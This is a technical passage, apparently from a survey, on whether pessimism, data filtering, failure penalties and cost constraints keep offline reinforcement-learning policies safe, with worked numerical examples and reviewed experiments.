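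The bound becomes informative when there are far more safe records. By the same formula, k is about 2.7, so the floor k/√n falls to one in a thousand at about 7.4 million safe records. A risky action with only 500 records would then be rejected because of its penalty. If it also had 7.4 million records, about 7,400 of them would be failures, which would lower its average. With 500 records of each action, neither the penalty nor the average reliably rules out the risky action.

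Yin and Wang's penalty doesn't solve the problem at this sample size either. If the data contain no failure, both estimated variances are zero and both penalties are about 103, so they cancel again. These penalties are larger than Hoeffding's until each action has about 1,450 records. Beyond that they are smaller, and the floor on the catastrophe bound reaches one in a thousand at about 103,000 safe records, compared with 7.4 million under Hoeffding's.

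### Dangerous actions the data omit, reveal or make look safe

How pessimism affects the choice of a dangerous action depends on what the dataset shows about that action. If the action never appears, pessimism usually keeps the agent away from it. The bandit algorithm in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* gives an untried action a penalty equal to the full range of rewards. When Yin and Wang make no assumptions about coverage, they treat every untried action as leading to an absorbing state with zero reward. Rewards in their setting are never negative, so this is the worst possible result. If a designer adds a failure with a reward of −1000 but leaves the absorbing state at zero, an untried action no longer gets the worst score.

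This protection steers the learner away from poorly recorded actions, whether they are good or bad. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pessimistic learner avoids regions with little data "even if the true value in those regions might be high". Yin and Wang give the example of a clumsy doctor who always uses one treatment. More of that doctor's records would not show whether another treatment is better, so part of the suboptimality remains however many patients the dataset contains. Pessimism also can't guide the agent in a state where no action has been recorded, because every action gets the same minimum score and the choice is arbitrary. The low value of such a state discourages the agent from heading there, but it can still end up there by chance.

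If the data contain the risky action and some of its failures, the learner avoids the action mainly because its observed average reward is low. One failure among 500 risky records lowers the average from 1 to about −1, and even a learner without pessimism picks the safe action. This happens only if the recorded reward includes the penalty for failure. If failure is recorded as 0, one failure lowers the average only to 0.998, and the learner keeps taking the risk.

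A penalty based on the range can make a learner choose the risky action even when a recorded catastrophe has lowered that action's average below the safe one's. Suppose the data contain 540 risky records, one of them a failure, and 500 safe ones. The risky action's average is −0.85, so a learner that compares averages picks the safe action. But the 40 extra records reduce the risky action's penalty to 58.5, which gives it a lower bound of −59.4, against −60.0 for the safe action, so LCB picks the risky action. Yin and Wang's penalty avoids this mistake because the failure raises the estimated variance, which adds about 7 to the risky action's penalty. The extra records subtract about 7.7, so the net reduction is smaller than the gap between the two averages, and the learner picks the safe action.

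The hardest case is an action that is common in the data but fails so rarely that no failure appears there. Drivers who follow the car ahead too closely produce thousands of uneventful records for every crash. Jiang and Xie describe pessimism as encouraging an agent to stay within the distribution of the data, but here the dangerous action is within that distribution. Each uneventful record shrinks the penalty, so the learner becomes more confident in the action. Some of that confidence is justified, since 500 records without a failure are evidence against a failure rate of one in ten. They are almost no evidence against a rate of one in 100,000, because at that rate 99.5 percent of datasets of 500 records would contain no failure. Yet if a failure reduces the return by a million, the action at that rate still loses an average of 10 per decision.

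With more data, rare failures appear. If the risky action fails once in a thousand times, 5,000 records of it have only a 0.7 percent chance of containing no failure, and a single failure at −1000 is just enough to bring the average below 0.8. The learner then avoids the action mainly because its estimate of the average is more accurate, and the penalty contributes little.

These calculations assume that the designer knows the worst possible outcome and includes it in the range. Suppose instead that a program takes the range from the data, and the 500 risky records contain no failure. The observed rewards are 0.8 and 1, so the apparent range is 0.2 and the penalty for each action shrinks from 60.8 to about 0.012. The learner then assigns the risky action a lower bound of 0.988, supposedly with 95 percent confidence, while its true value is −0.001. The bound is wrong in every dataset without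 a failure, which is about 61 percent of them, instead of in at most 5 percent.

PEVI's guarantee no longer applies, because the penalty doesn't cover the true error. Four extra safe records wouldn't change the choice either, since even removing the safe action's penalty entirely would raise its score by only 0.012. Hoeffding's inequality requires a range that contains every possible outcome. Records without a catastrophe can't show how bad one would be, so the designer has to set the range using other knowledge.

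## When staying close to the data keeps a policy safe

Pessimism gives little protection against a danger that looks harmless in the data. But if the data contain no dangerous behavior, a learner that avoids everything missing from them should be safe. Li, Misra and colleagues use this idea in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) to make the strongest case that pessimism about return produces safety. They train learners on deliberately wrong rewards and find that many behave well anyway.

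Li, Misra and colleagues' first example is the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and staying upright. An episode ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps. In one D4RL dataset, the policy that collected the data stayed up for 457 steps on average. The researchers reversed the sign of every reward in this dataset, so that staying up counted against the robot, and then used it to train a policy with a pessimistic method called ATAC. The new policy stayed up for 998 steps. It scored 91.5 on the original reward, compared with 84.8 for ATAC trained on the original reward.

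### A constraint nobody wrote down

The explanation depends on the support of the data, the set of states and actions that the data-collecting process has some chance of recording. The data contain no rewards from outside the support, so a pessimistic learner has to allow for very bad ones there. Specifically, it must do nearly as well as any well-covered policy under every reward function that matches the recorded rewards inside the support and takes any values from −R to 1 outside it. One such function is the recorded reward minus a penalty λ for each step outside the support.

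Let π† be the best policy that never leaves the support, and let F be the expected discounted number of steps that the learned policy π̂ takes outside it. If π̂ falls short of π† by at most e under the fined reward, then

V(π†) − [V(π̂) − λF] ≤ e

F ≤ (e + V(π̂) − V(π†)) / λ

Here V is the expected return under the recorded reward, whether or not that reward is correct. The second line has the same form as the earlier limit on the catastrophe rate, with leaving the data's support in place of the catastrophe and λ in place of the catastrophe's cost. A learner pessimistic enough to allow for a large λ therefore acts as if told to maximize the recorded reward without ever leaving that support.

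Li, Misra and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct and prove that nine algorithms have it. The nine include MOReL but not CQL. They also include MOPO, provided that its penalty outside the support is about as large as the highest possible value.

Their safety guarantee holds with high probability over datasets:

(1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(the policy has left the support by step t) ≤ ι

The bound ι shrinks toward zero as the learner becomes more pessimistic and the data grow. The left side equals the probability of leaving the support during an episode that ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, such an episode lasts 100 steps on average, so the guarantee barely constrains what happens at step 1,000. It can also require a lot of data. For a version of MOReL, Li, Misra and colleagues prove a bound on e that shrinks as N^(−1/4), where N is the number of records, so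 making the bound ten times smaller takes ten thousand times as much data.

Staying close to the data keeps a policy safe if the data's support contains only safe states and some policy can stay inside that support. With high probability, the learned policy then visits only safe states, whatever the recorded rewards. The policy that collected the data need not be safe. The one that collected the hopper data did let the hopper fall, but the records end at that point, so they contain no experience of lying on the ground.

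### The lava grid

A five-by-five grid world shows the mechanism. The agent starts in a corner and has 20 steps to reach a key. The reward is 1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava, and −0.01 for every other move. The dataset has 500 episodes. In 400 of them, the agent runs into the lava and the recording stops. In the other 100, it follows the best route to the key and stays there, so those recordings last the full 20 steps.

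Behavior cloning copies the most common recorded action in each state, so it enters the lava and gets a return of −1.19. PEVI reaches the key and gets 0.92, the best possible return, whether it is given the true rewards, zeros, random numbers or the true rewards with their signs reversed.

PEVI succeeds because the data contain no actions taken from inside the lava. It gives a state with no recorded actions a floor value below any possible return, and so avoids routes that lead there. The floor must be low enough to outweigh the reward for touching lava. With the signs reversed, touching lava gives a reward of 1 and the key gives −1, so the lowest possible return is −1. The floor in the experiment was −2 or lower. Leaving out the penalties for scarce data, this makes the lava route worth at most about 1 − 2 = −1, slightly less than the key route's −0.92. With a floor of −1, the lava route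 would have been worth about 0, and PEVI would have taken it.

### Sixteen thousand agents

Staying within the data makes a policy safe if the data are safe, but it makes the policy good at its task only if the data also have what Li, Misra and colleagues call a positive bias. Data have this bias when any policy that stays within their support and scores well on the wrong reward also scores nearly as high as possible on the true one. Data from an optimal policy have it because following that policy is the only way to stay within their support. Data in which longer episodes are better, as in the lava grid, also have it.

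To see how common the bias is, they trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. The table gives ATAC's average scores, measured by the true reward, on six of the D4RL datasets.

| Dataset | Data-collecting policy | Trained on true reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
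| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, mixed | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 14.8 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| Halfcheetah, medium | 40.7 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

Wrong rewards do the most harm where the data contain many ways to survive. The half-cheetah's episodes always last 1,000 steps, so good and bad runs survive equally long. The mixed datasets, which D4RL labels "medium-replay", contain the behavior of many different policies. Li, Misra and colleagues conclude that more varied data can hurt when the reward is unreliable, contrary to the usual advice to collect data that is as varied as possible.

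On the mixed hopper data, however, PSPI, the other provably pessimistic method in the study, earned a low return with negated rewards but remained safe. It scored only 31.0, against 101.4 with true rewards, yet its hopper stayed up for all 1,000 steps in every test. The policies that produced the data lasted 197 steps on average.

On Meta-World, ATAC inserted a peg in 92 percent of trials after training on negated rewards and in 82 percent after training on true ones. Imitation succeeded in 58 percent. The experimenters introduced part of the bias by ending each episode at success. The original benchmark doesn't end episodes this way, and its data generally lack the bias.

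CQL was much less reliable. On the medium walker data with zero rewards, its robot fell after 105 steps on average, compared with 840 for the policy that collected the data. Before training on wrong rewards, Li, Misra and colleagues deleted every transition in which a robot fell, to keep the fallen state out of the data's support. This deletion contributed more to CQL's early falls than the wrong reward did. When they deleted the falls but kept the true rewards, CQL's walker still lasted only 130 steps, compared with 991 when the falls were left in.

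Deleting the falls sometimes helped ATAC a great deal. On hopper data from a random policy, its robot lasted 79 steps when trained on the true rewards with falls included and 567 with falls deleted. So some of the safety in these experiments came from people identifying the failures and removing them. The experimenters also tested up to four degrees of pessimism in the simulator for each dataset and reward and kept the one with the best true score, which a hospital with only old records couldn't do.

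Shin, Dragan and Brown also found independently, in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), that constant rewards work about as well as the true ones on many D4RL datasets. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same three wrong rewards to screen out datasets on which a learner can succeed without knowing the true reward.

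### Removing the unsafe records

If safe data are enough to keep a policy safe, a designer could delete the unsafe records and train an ordinary pessimistic learner on the rest. Li, Misra and colleagues tried this on 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, a benchmark in which simulated robots incur a cost for unsafe steps. They removed every transition with a cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on what remained. They compared these with the best specialized safety method for each task, which had access to all the data and the cost limit. Costs in the table are scaled so that 1 is the limit, a total of 34.29 per episode.

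| Task | ATAC | PSPI | Best specialized method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPush1 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| CarButton1 | 1.25 | 1.11 | 1.60 |
| PointGoal2 | 2.30 | 2.55 | 1.31 |
| PointCircle1 | 2.79 | 2.39 | 0.69 |
| CarCircle2 | 5.96 | 5.99 | 2.53 |

ATAC stayed within the limit on 9 of the 16 tasks, PSPI on 6 and the specialized methods on 7. This is a good result for a method trained without cost data, although on CarButton1 ATAC's lower cost came with a reward of −0.06, against 0.21 for the specialized method. The worst results were on the four circle tasks. Li, Misra and colleagues suspect that safe behavior is hard to learn from these datasets, since other methods also did poorly on them, but one specialized method met the limit on PointCircle1.

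The experiment is less encouraging as a test of the theorem. A policy that keeps to cost-free records should incur almost no cost. The lowest figure for either learner on any task, 0.51, is still about 17 per episode, so even the best of these policies regularly left the safe data. One likely reason is that positions and speeds vary continuously, and a neural network has to estimate where the support ends. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) acknowledges a related problem. A policy fitted only to safe transitions can still give some probability to states outside them, so it doesn't strictly guarantee safety when it runs. Deleting transitions may also leave no policy that can stay inside the remaining data, which would break the second condition.

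Other filters work on whole episodes. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discards every episode whose total cost exceeds the limit, so an episode with a few unsafe steps can remain. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) does not need a cost for each step. It learns from pairs of short segments labelled by which is safer, and checks the result on a random sample of episodes labelled as over or under the limit. In its experiments, these labels came from the benchmark's cost function, so they contained no human mistakes.

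### Near-misses, chance and human supervisors

Filtering removes crashes but keeps near-misses. A car that brakes and stops half a metre from a wall is in a safe state, and the theorem applies to that state as it does to any other inside the support. If the reward favours speed, training can favour these records because late braking saves time. A car that brakes this late would crash if its stopping distance were slightly longer.

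The problem is worse when the same action can lead to either a near-miss or a crash by chance. Suppose the data contain 100,000 records of the risky action from the two-action problem, about 100 of them failures. An ordinary learner would see that the action's average return is low, but if the designer deletes the failures, the average becomes exactly 1. The theorem assumes that next states occur as often in the data as in the real environment, and deleting records by their outcome violates this assumption. The problem doesn't arise in a deterministic world such as the lava grid, because an action that led to safety once always will.

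A better way to remove failures from the data is to keep the step into the failure and delete only what comes after, as in the lava records. The data then show that the risky action leads to an unrecorded state once in a thousand times. If the step itself gives no reward, the action's value is 0.999 + 0.001f, where f is the floor value of that state. This is less than the safe action's 0.8 only if f is below −199. Choosing how pessimistic to be about unrecorded states therefore means choosing how large a penalty to put on failure.

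Chance also makes the theorem's two conditions hard to satisfy together. On a real road, even the best driver has some probability of crashing. If the data-collecting process could have recorded a crash, the support contains an unsafe state, even if no crash appears in the dataset. If the process always stops recording before a crash, no policy can be certain of staying inside the support. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead estimates a range for each transition probability from the data and uses these ranges to compute a shield, which blocks actions that make reaching an unsafe state too likely. The designer has to specify which states are unsafe.

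Human supervision can produce the kind of data the theorem needs. If recording stops when a safety driver takes over, before a test car gets into trouble, the data don't show what follows the dangerous states, and a pessimistic learner will avoid them. Li, Misra and colleagues prove that data have a positive bias if the people collecting them rule out every action after which even the best policy could no longer do well. They see this as a major advantage in medicine and other fields where collecting examples of harm would be unethical.

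However, it matters how the supervisor's actions are recorded. Suppose the driver corrects the steering, but the log contains only the car's commands. The data then show a swerve toward the kerb followed by a safe return to the lane. The swerve is within the support of the data and every recorded state is safe, but the car will hit the kerb if it repeats the swerve without the driver. As with the deleted failures, the recorded next state is not the one the action would normally cause.

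Several recent methods use explicit information about danger rather than relying only on what the data covers. *Learning Conservative Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data* (2025) describes earlier safety filters that treat familiar states as safe and unfamiliar ones as unsafe. Its own filter learns from states that people have labelled safe or unsafe, and is also cautious about unfamiliar ones. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses collision records only to mark unsafe regions, and uses successful runs to teach the robot what to do. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) uses a description of the safety rule in ordinary language to make up for having few examples of violations in the data.

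## Penalties and absorbing failure states

A designer who knows which states are catastrophes can write them into the reward, instead of relying on the data to leave them out, and then use any algorithm that maximizes expected return. The mildest way is to end the episode, so that the agent earns nothing more. The designer can also add a one-time penalty, so that the episode ends with a reward of −c, or make the failure an absorbing state that gives −C at every step from then on. At the moment of failure, the absorbing state is worth −C/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99 a penalty of 2 per step equals a one-time penalty of 200.

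All of these treat failure as permanent. In some simulators, though, a car that has hit a pedestrian keeps driving, and the current state doesn't record the collision. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) describes the usual fix, which is to add a yes-or-no variable to the state that records whether the system has ever been in an unsafe state. The reward can then depend on that variable.

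### When termination is a deterrent

Termination is worth 0, so it deters an agent only if continuing is worth more than 0. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, an endless episode is worth 100, and the agent loses that much by ending it. With a reward of −1 per step, which designers use to make a robot hurry, an endless episode is worth −100, and the agent gains by ending it.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes two tasks that test whether an agent ends an episode early only when it should. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. It should keep moving between the first two states in the task where every reward is +1, and enter the third in the task where every reward is −1.

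A penalty on every step can lead an agent to enter an unsafe state because doing so ends the episode sooner. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an unsafe state is one step from the start and the goal is two steps away. Each step has a reward of −1. If entering the unsafe state is penalized no more than any other step, the best policy goes there. Reaching the goal gives a total reward of −2, so the penalty for the unsafe state has to exceed 2 for the best policy to avoid it.

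Designers of walking robots often avoid the problem with a survival bonus, a constant reward for every step before a fall. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, still uses one to discourage early termination and keep the total reward positive. A bonus of b per step increases the return lost by falling by up to b/(1 − γ), which is 100 when b = 1 and γ = 0.99. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated walker and scored all the policies without counting the bonus. A bonus of 1 worked best. Without a bonus, a basic gait was too hard to find, and with a bonus of 5, the agent collected the bonus and neglected the rest of the reward.

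*Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022), which studies agents that a human can stop, argues that avoiding termination and maximizing reward are aligned goals, since an agent that survives longer collects more. This is true when rewards are positive, but it doesn't make termination a strong enough deterrent. Suppose the two-action problem repeats until a failure ends it, with γ = 0.99. Always taking the safe action is worth 0.8/0.01 = 80. Always taking the risky action is worth

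0.999 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 90.9

The agent therefore takes the risk every time, even though it loses all later reward if the action fails. Termination alone is enough to deter it only if the risky action fails more often than about once in 400 decisions.

### The penalty threshold when nothing is left to chance

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) shows how large a penalty must be in deterministic environments. The engineer lists the unsafe states, which become absorbing states with a reward of −C per step.

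Some states make failure inevitable without being failures themselves. Thomas and colleagues call these states irrecoverable, and give the example of a car that is too fast and too close to a pedestrian to stop in time, even if it brakes at once. The engineer doesn't have to list them, but failure must follow within H steps of entering one, whatever the agent does. For the car, H is the time it takes to brake to a standstill.

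Let every ordinary reward lie between rₘᵢₙ and rₘₐₓ. An action that makes failure inevitable earns at most rₘₐₓ for H steps and −C forever after, which is worth

( rₘₐₓ(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ ) / (1 − γ)

A safe action leads to a state from which the agent can avoid failure forever. At worst it earns rₘᵢₙ at every step, which is worth rₘᵢₙ/(1 − γ). The safe action is better whenever the first quantity is below the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and solving for C gives

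C > (rₘₐₓ − rₘᵢₙ)/γᴴ − rₘₐₓ

For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, γᴴ is about 0.904, so C must exceed 1/0.904 − 1, or about 0.106 per step. This is equivalent to a one-time penalty of about 10.6. The penalty can be this small because it only has to outweigh the rewards an agent collects on its way to failure, at most ten rewards of 1. The required penalty grows quickly if failure takes longer, because later penalties are discounted more.

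| Steps until inevitable failure (H) | Minimum penalty per step | Equivalent one-time penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.106 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | about 15,100 |

In the formula, a survival bonus lowers the threshold. If the designer adds 1 to every reward, so that rewards lie between 1 and 2, the threshold for H = 10 falls to about −0.89. Any C of zero or more then meets the condition, so termination alone is enough. If the designer subtracts 1 instead, the threshold rises to 1.106.

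Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove a closely related theorem for one-time penalties, also for deterministic systems. If failure always follows within a fixed time once it has become inevitable, any penalty above some finite threshold makes every optimal policy safe from every state where safety is still possible. Such a policy also has the highest return of all safe policies. With the same numbers as above, their formula gives a threshold of about 12.7 if a safe state may be worth nothing, and a lower threshold if every safe state is worth at least some positive amount.

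They computed the thresholds for a toy satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, with γ = 0.6. If the only reward is 1 for resting exactly at the target, any positive penalty is enough. Designers usually prefer rewards that give more frequent feedback, and these can raise the threshold a lot. With a reward of 1 for being near the target at any speed, the threshold is 111, because the satellite can collect reward while moving too fast to avoid a crash. With a reward that discourages high speeds and use of the thruster, the threshold is 136.

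Because the required penalty grows exponentially with the time to failure, Massiani and colleagues recommend penalizing the earliest event that makes failure certain. In their example, a robot on a shelf falls if it drives over the edge and breaks when it hits the ground. A penalty for going over the edge can be smaller than one for hitting the ground.

Both results require a fully safe policy to exist. Thomas and colleagues compare a safe action with an unsafe one, so their result covers only states where a safe action is still available. Massiani and colleagues assume the agent starts in a state from which some policy avoids failure forever.

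### A pessimistic backup that recognizes irrecoverable states

An agent that knew the environment perfectly could compute these values directly. Thomas and colleagues also treat the case where it has only a learned model, and their method combines the failure penalty with pessimism. The model predicts a set of possible next states for each action, and they call it calibrated if the set always includes the true one. Their "Bellmin" backup values an action by the worst state in the set:

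Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min max Q(s′, a′)

The pessimistic update is the Q-learning formula with an added minimum over the next states s′ that are possible under the model. In a failed state, the reward r is −C, where C is the penalty for failure. If the model is calibrated, the estimate Q never exceeds the true value.

With C above the threshold, every action that makes failure inevitable has a true value below rₘᵢₙ/(1 − γ) and an even lower pessimistic value. So if any action has a pessimistic value of at least rₘᵢₙ/(1 − γ), the action with the highest pessimistic value must be safe. The agent can check whether any action meets this bound before it acts. If one does, pessimism about return prevents catastrophe, provided that the failure states are listed, the penalty is large enough, the model is calibrated and the environment is deterministic. Far from its data, however, a calibrated model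 has to allow for many next states, so every action's pessimistic value may fall below the bound, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee.

The algorithm Thomas and colleagues tested departs from this theory by averaging over the predictions of several learned models. Taking the minimum worked less well, probably because it was too conservative and discouraged exploration. On four simulated robots, the algorithm's return was similar to or higher than that of several other safe learning methods, with a fraction of their safety violations. It still had violations while it learned, and unlike an offline learner it kept collecting new data. They had removed the survival bonus from three of the four tasks so that the reward wouldn't already encode the safety goal.

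### When failure is a matter of chance

In the two-action problem, the risky action usually does no harm, and the penalty has to make up for that. If the action fails with probability p, its expected return with a one-time penalty c is (1 − p) − pc. This is below the safe action's 0.8 only if

c > 0.2/p − 1

At a failure probability of 0.001, the penalty must exceed 199, the threshold given earlier. At one in a million, it must exceed 199,999. The extra reward from taking the risk is 0.2 in both cases, so a rarer failure needs a larger penalty to offset that reward.

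If the safe action can fail too, the difference between the two failure probabilities determines the penalty threshold. Suppose the safe action fails half as often as the risky one, with probability 0.0005. The penalty then has to exceed about 399 instead of 199. As the two probabilities approach each other, the threshold grows without limit.

This gap between safe and unsafe choices makes theorems about random environments harder. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension of their result in which an action counts as irrecoverable if the agent will eventually fail with probability at least p whatever it does next. They assume that it then fails within H steps with probability at least q. Their condition on the penalty C has qγᴴ − p in the denominator. But q can't exceed p, as they note, so the denominator is negative, and with rewards between 0 and 1 no positive C satisfies the inequality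 they start from. An action that counts as safe may fail almost as often as an irrecoverable one, and a higher penalty lowers the value of both. The argument works if an action counts as safe only when its probability of failure is below qγᴴ.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues put the gap into their formula. They study tasks without discounting that end in either a goal or an unsafe state, and they define a safe policy as one with the lowest achievable probability of ending in an unsafe state. Their "Minmax penalty" sets the reward for failure to

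(Rₘᵢₙ − Rₘₐₓ) · D/Δ

or to Rₘᵢₙ if that is lower. Rₘᵢₙ and Rₘₐₓ are the lowest and highest rewards in the task. D is the longest average time that any policy takes to finish, and Δ, which they call controllability, is the smallest difference in the probability of a safe ending between two relevant policies. They prove that any lower reward for failure makes every optimal policy safe in their sense, whatever the task rewards.

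In the two-action problem with failure originally valued at 0, D is 1 and Δ is 0.001, so the formula gives −1000. A penalty of 200 is enough in this problem, but the formula gives a larger one because it also covers the case where the safe action has no reward. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that any penalty smaller than the formula's leads to unsafe policies, which is not true here.

ROSARL doesn't assume that a fully safe policy exists, so its guarantee is weaker. A policy counts as "safe" if no other policy fails less often. In one experiment, the agent starts next to lava, and a random action sometimes replaces the one it chose. The failure rate rises with the amount of randomness, because even under the best policy the agent sometimes ends up in the lava.

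Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, keep the stricter aim of zero violations. Their AI agent can act on its own or ask a human, and the human can trust it or step in. Both share a reward that charges λ for an unsafe action and small costs for asking and overseeing. Overman and Bayati assume that some joint policy is completely safe, and that every policy that isn't causes a violation with probability at least η. Every optimal policy is then safe if

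λ > (cost of asking + cost of overseeing) / ((1 − γ)η)

In the grid world experiment, each cost is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, so the penalty threshold is at least 20/η. The experiment used a penalty of 50, which meets the threshold only if every unsafe policy causes a violation at least 40 percent of the time. Training still reached zero violations, so the theorem can require a larger penalty than a particular problem needs.

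The assumption about η is stronger than it looks, because a policy can make failure arbitrarily unlikely by picking the risky action rarely enough. If the action fails once in a thousand tries, a policy that picks it once in a thousand decisions fails once in a million. No positive η covers all such policies, so the assumption can hold only if randomization is restricted. The proof also applies λ in full however late a violation happens. If a violation can come H steps late, λ must be larger by a further factor of 1/γᴴ to offset discounting, as in the deterministic case.

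A designer could try to avoid these calculations by making the penalty infinite. *The Weakest Link* (2026), which applies the idea to training language models, shows that a policy with a finite value must then satisfy the constraint with probability 1. If no policy can do that, every policy has a value of minus infinity. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the corresponding condition for random environments: an optimal policy exists only in states from which some policy can stay within the constraints under every possible transition. If even the best driver has some chance of crashing on a road, an infinite penalty for crashing gives that driver the same value as a drunk driver.

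A finite penalty can also fail to single out the best policy when the designer accepts some risk. Suppose a failure rate of 0.0005 per decision is tolerable in the two-action problem. The best policy then takes the risky action half the time. But the agent always takes that action if the penalty is below 199 and never takes it if the penalty is above 199. At exactly 199 the two actions are worth the same, so every mixture is optimal, including always taking the risk. Massiani and colleagues use a similar example to argue that penalties alone are unsuitable when a designer permits some risk.

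### The practical costs of a large penalty

Designers may not need to know the threshold, because they can choose a penalty that is certainly above it. Massiani and colleagues prove that a larger penalty does not harm optimality in their setting, because the best safe policy never fails and so never incurs the penalty. This reasoning requires that a fully safe policy exists. If every policy sometimes fails, each increase in the penalty makes the agent give up more reward for ever smaller reductions in risk, and Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm optimality.

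Even where the theorem applies, it describes an agent that computes values exactly, whereas a learner has to estimate them, and large, rare penalties make the estimates noisy. With a failure probability of 0.001 and a penalty of 199, the risky action's outcomes have a standard deviation of about 6.3, so estimating their average with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 4,000 records. With a failure probability of one in a million and a penalty of 199,999, the standard deviation is 200 and the same precision takes 4 million records. A pessimistic learner's confidence penalties also grow with the size of the failure penalty.

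Neural networks make this worse because they learn from small random batches. With 256 records per batch, the size Thomas and colleagues use, about one batch in 3,900 would contain a one-in-a-million failure, and that failure would lower the batch's average reward by about 780. *CSPO* (2026) notes that the large coefficients penalty methods often need can increase the variance of training updates and produce overly conservative behavior.

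Many popular algorithms also reward the policy for randomness, which helps exploration. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, show that no finite penalty makes such a policy completely safe, because it gives every action some probability. A large enough penalty can make each unsafe action as unlikely as the designer likes, and above a finite threshold, an agent that always takes the policy's most likely action is safe. They say that in theory the highest possible penalty is best, but that too high a penalty can make learned value estimates numerically unstable. When they trained a simulated hopper with a penalty of 500 and a strong reward for randomness, some of the resulting policies stood still and collected the survival bonus.

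Large penalties can also slow learning. Thomas and colleagues found that raising C reduced violations but slowed the growth of reward, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that learning took longer to converge with large penalties in their lava world. In practice, designers often choose the penalty's size by trial and error. For one of the methods they compared with their own, Thomas and colleagues tried safety weights of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and chose 1,000 for two of the robots and 1 for the other two. Such a search is easy in a simulator, but in the real world each setting that is too low can cause a catastrophe.

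Instead of this search, ROSARL has the agent estimate the penalty as the lowest value it has seen minus the highest, and update the estimate as it learns. On a simulated navigation task, the agent failed far less often than agents trained with methods that constrain average cost, but it also earned a lower return. The estimate sets Δ to 1, which is correct only in a deterministic environment. In a stochastic one, the agent learns how large the penalty should be by repeatedly entering unsafe states and gradually raising the penalty.

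All these methods also need someone to specify the failures in advance. Thomas and colleagues give examples an engineer could plausibly list, such as a car on the wrong side of the road or a spike in a patient's blood glucose. An unlisted harm keeps its ordinary reward, and a large penalty on the listed failures can even make that harm more likely. If the penalty for a collision is 200,000, an agent would give up to 0.2 of ordinary reward to lower the probability of a collision by one in a million. If swerving onto a crowded pavement is unlisted and lowers the risk of a listed collision, the penalty gives the agent a reason to swerve.

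## Constraints on average cost, on probability and on every episode

A designer may know what failure rate is tolerable without knowing what penalty would produce it. A constrained Markov decision process lets the designer state the limit directly. It adds a cost c(s, a), separate from the reward, and a limit l on the average total cost of an episode. The agent then has to

maximize E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ l

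The limit is called an expected-cost constraint. Ordinary value iteration can't handle it, because the risk an agent can afford in one state depends on the risks it takes in all the others. For small problems, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a linear program whose unknowns are how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. Larger problems usually call for the Lagrangian:

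min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of [ V_r(π) − λ( V_c(π) − l ) ]

Here V_r and V_c are the expected reward and the expected cost, and the multiplier λ acts as a penalty per unit of cost. The learner improves the policy for the current λ, then raises λ if the expected cost is above the limit and lowers it if the expected cost is below. According to *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the problem with the multiplier has the same optimal value as the original problem if some policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit.

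In the two-action problem, with a cost of 1 per failure and a limit of 0.0005, λ settles at 199, the penalty threshold at which the agent switches from always taking the risk to never taking it. Training can swing between these extremes, so the policy from the last round may exceed the limit even if the average over all rounds meets it. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) likewise attributes the instability of a Lagrangian method to the difficulty of tuning the multiplier. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* that offline learning makes this worse because errors in the reward estimate, the cost estimate and the policy feed into one another.

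### Three requirements called safety

Let C be the total cost of one episode, without discounting. Researchers may call a policy safe if it meets any of these requirements:

- **On average:** E[C] ≤ l
- **With high probability:** P(C > b) ≤ δ, where b is the highest acceptable cost of one episode
- **In every episode:** P(C ≤ b) = 1

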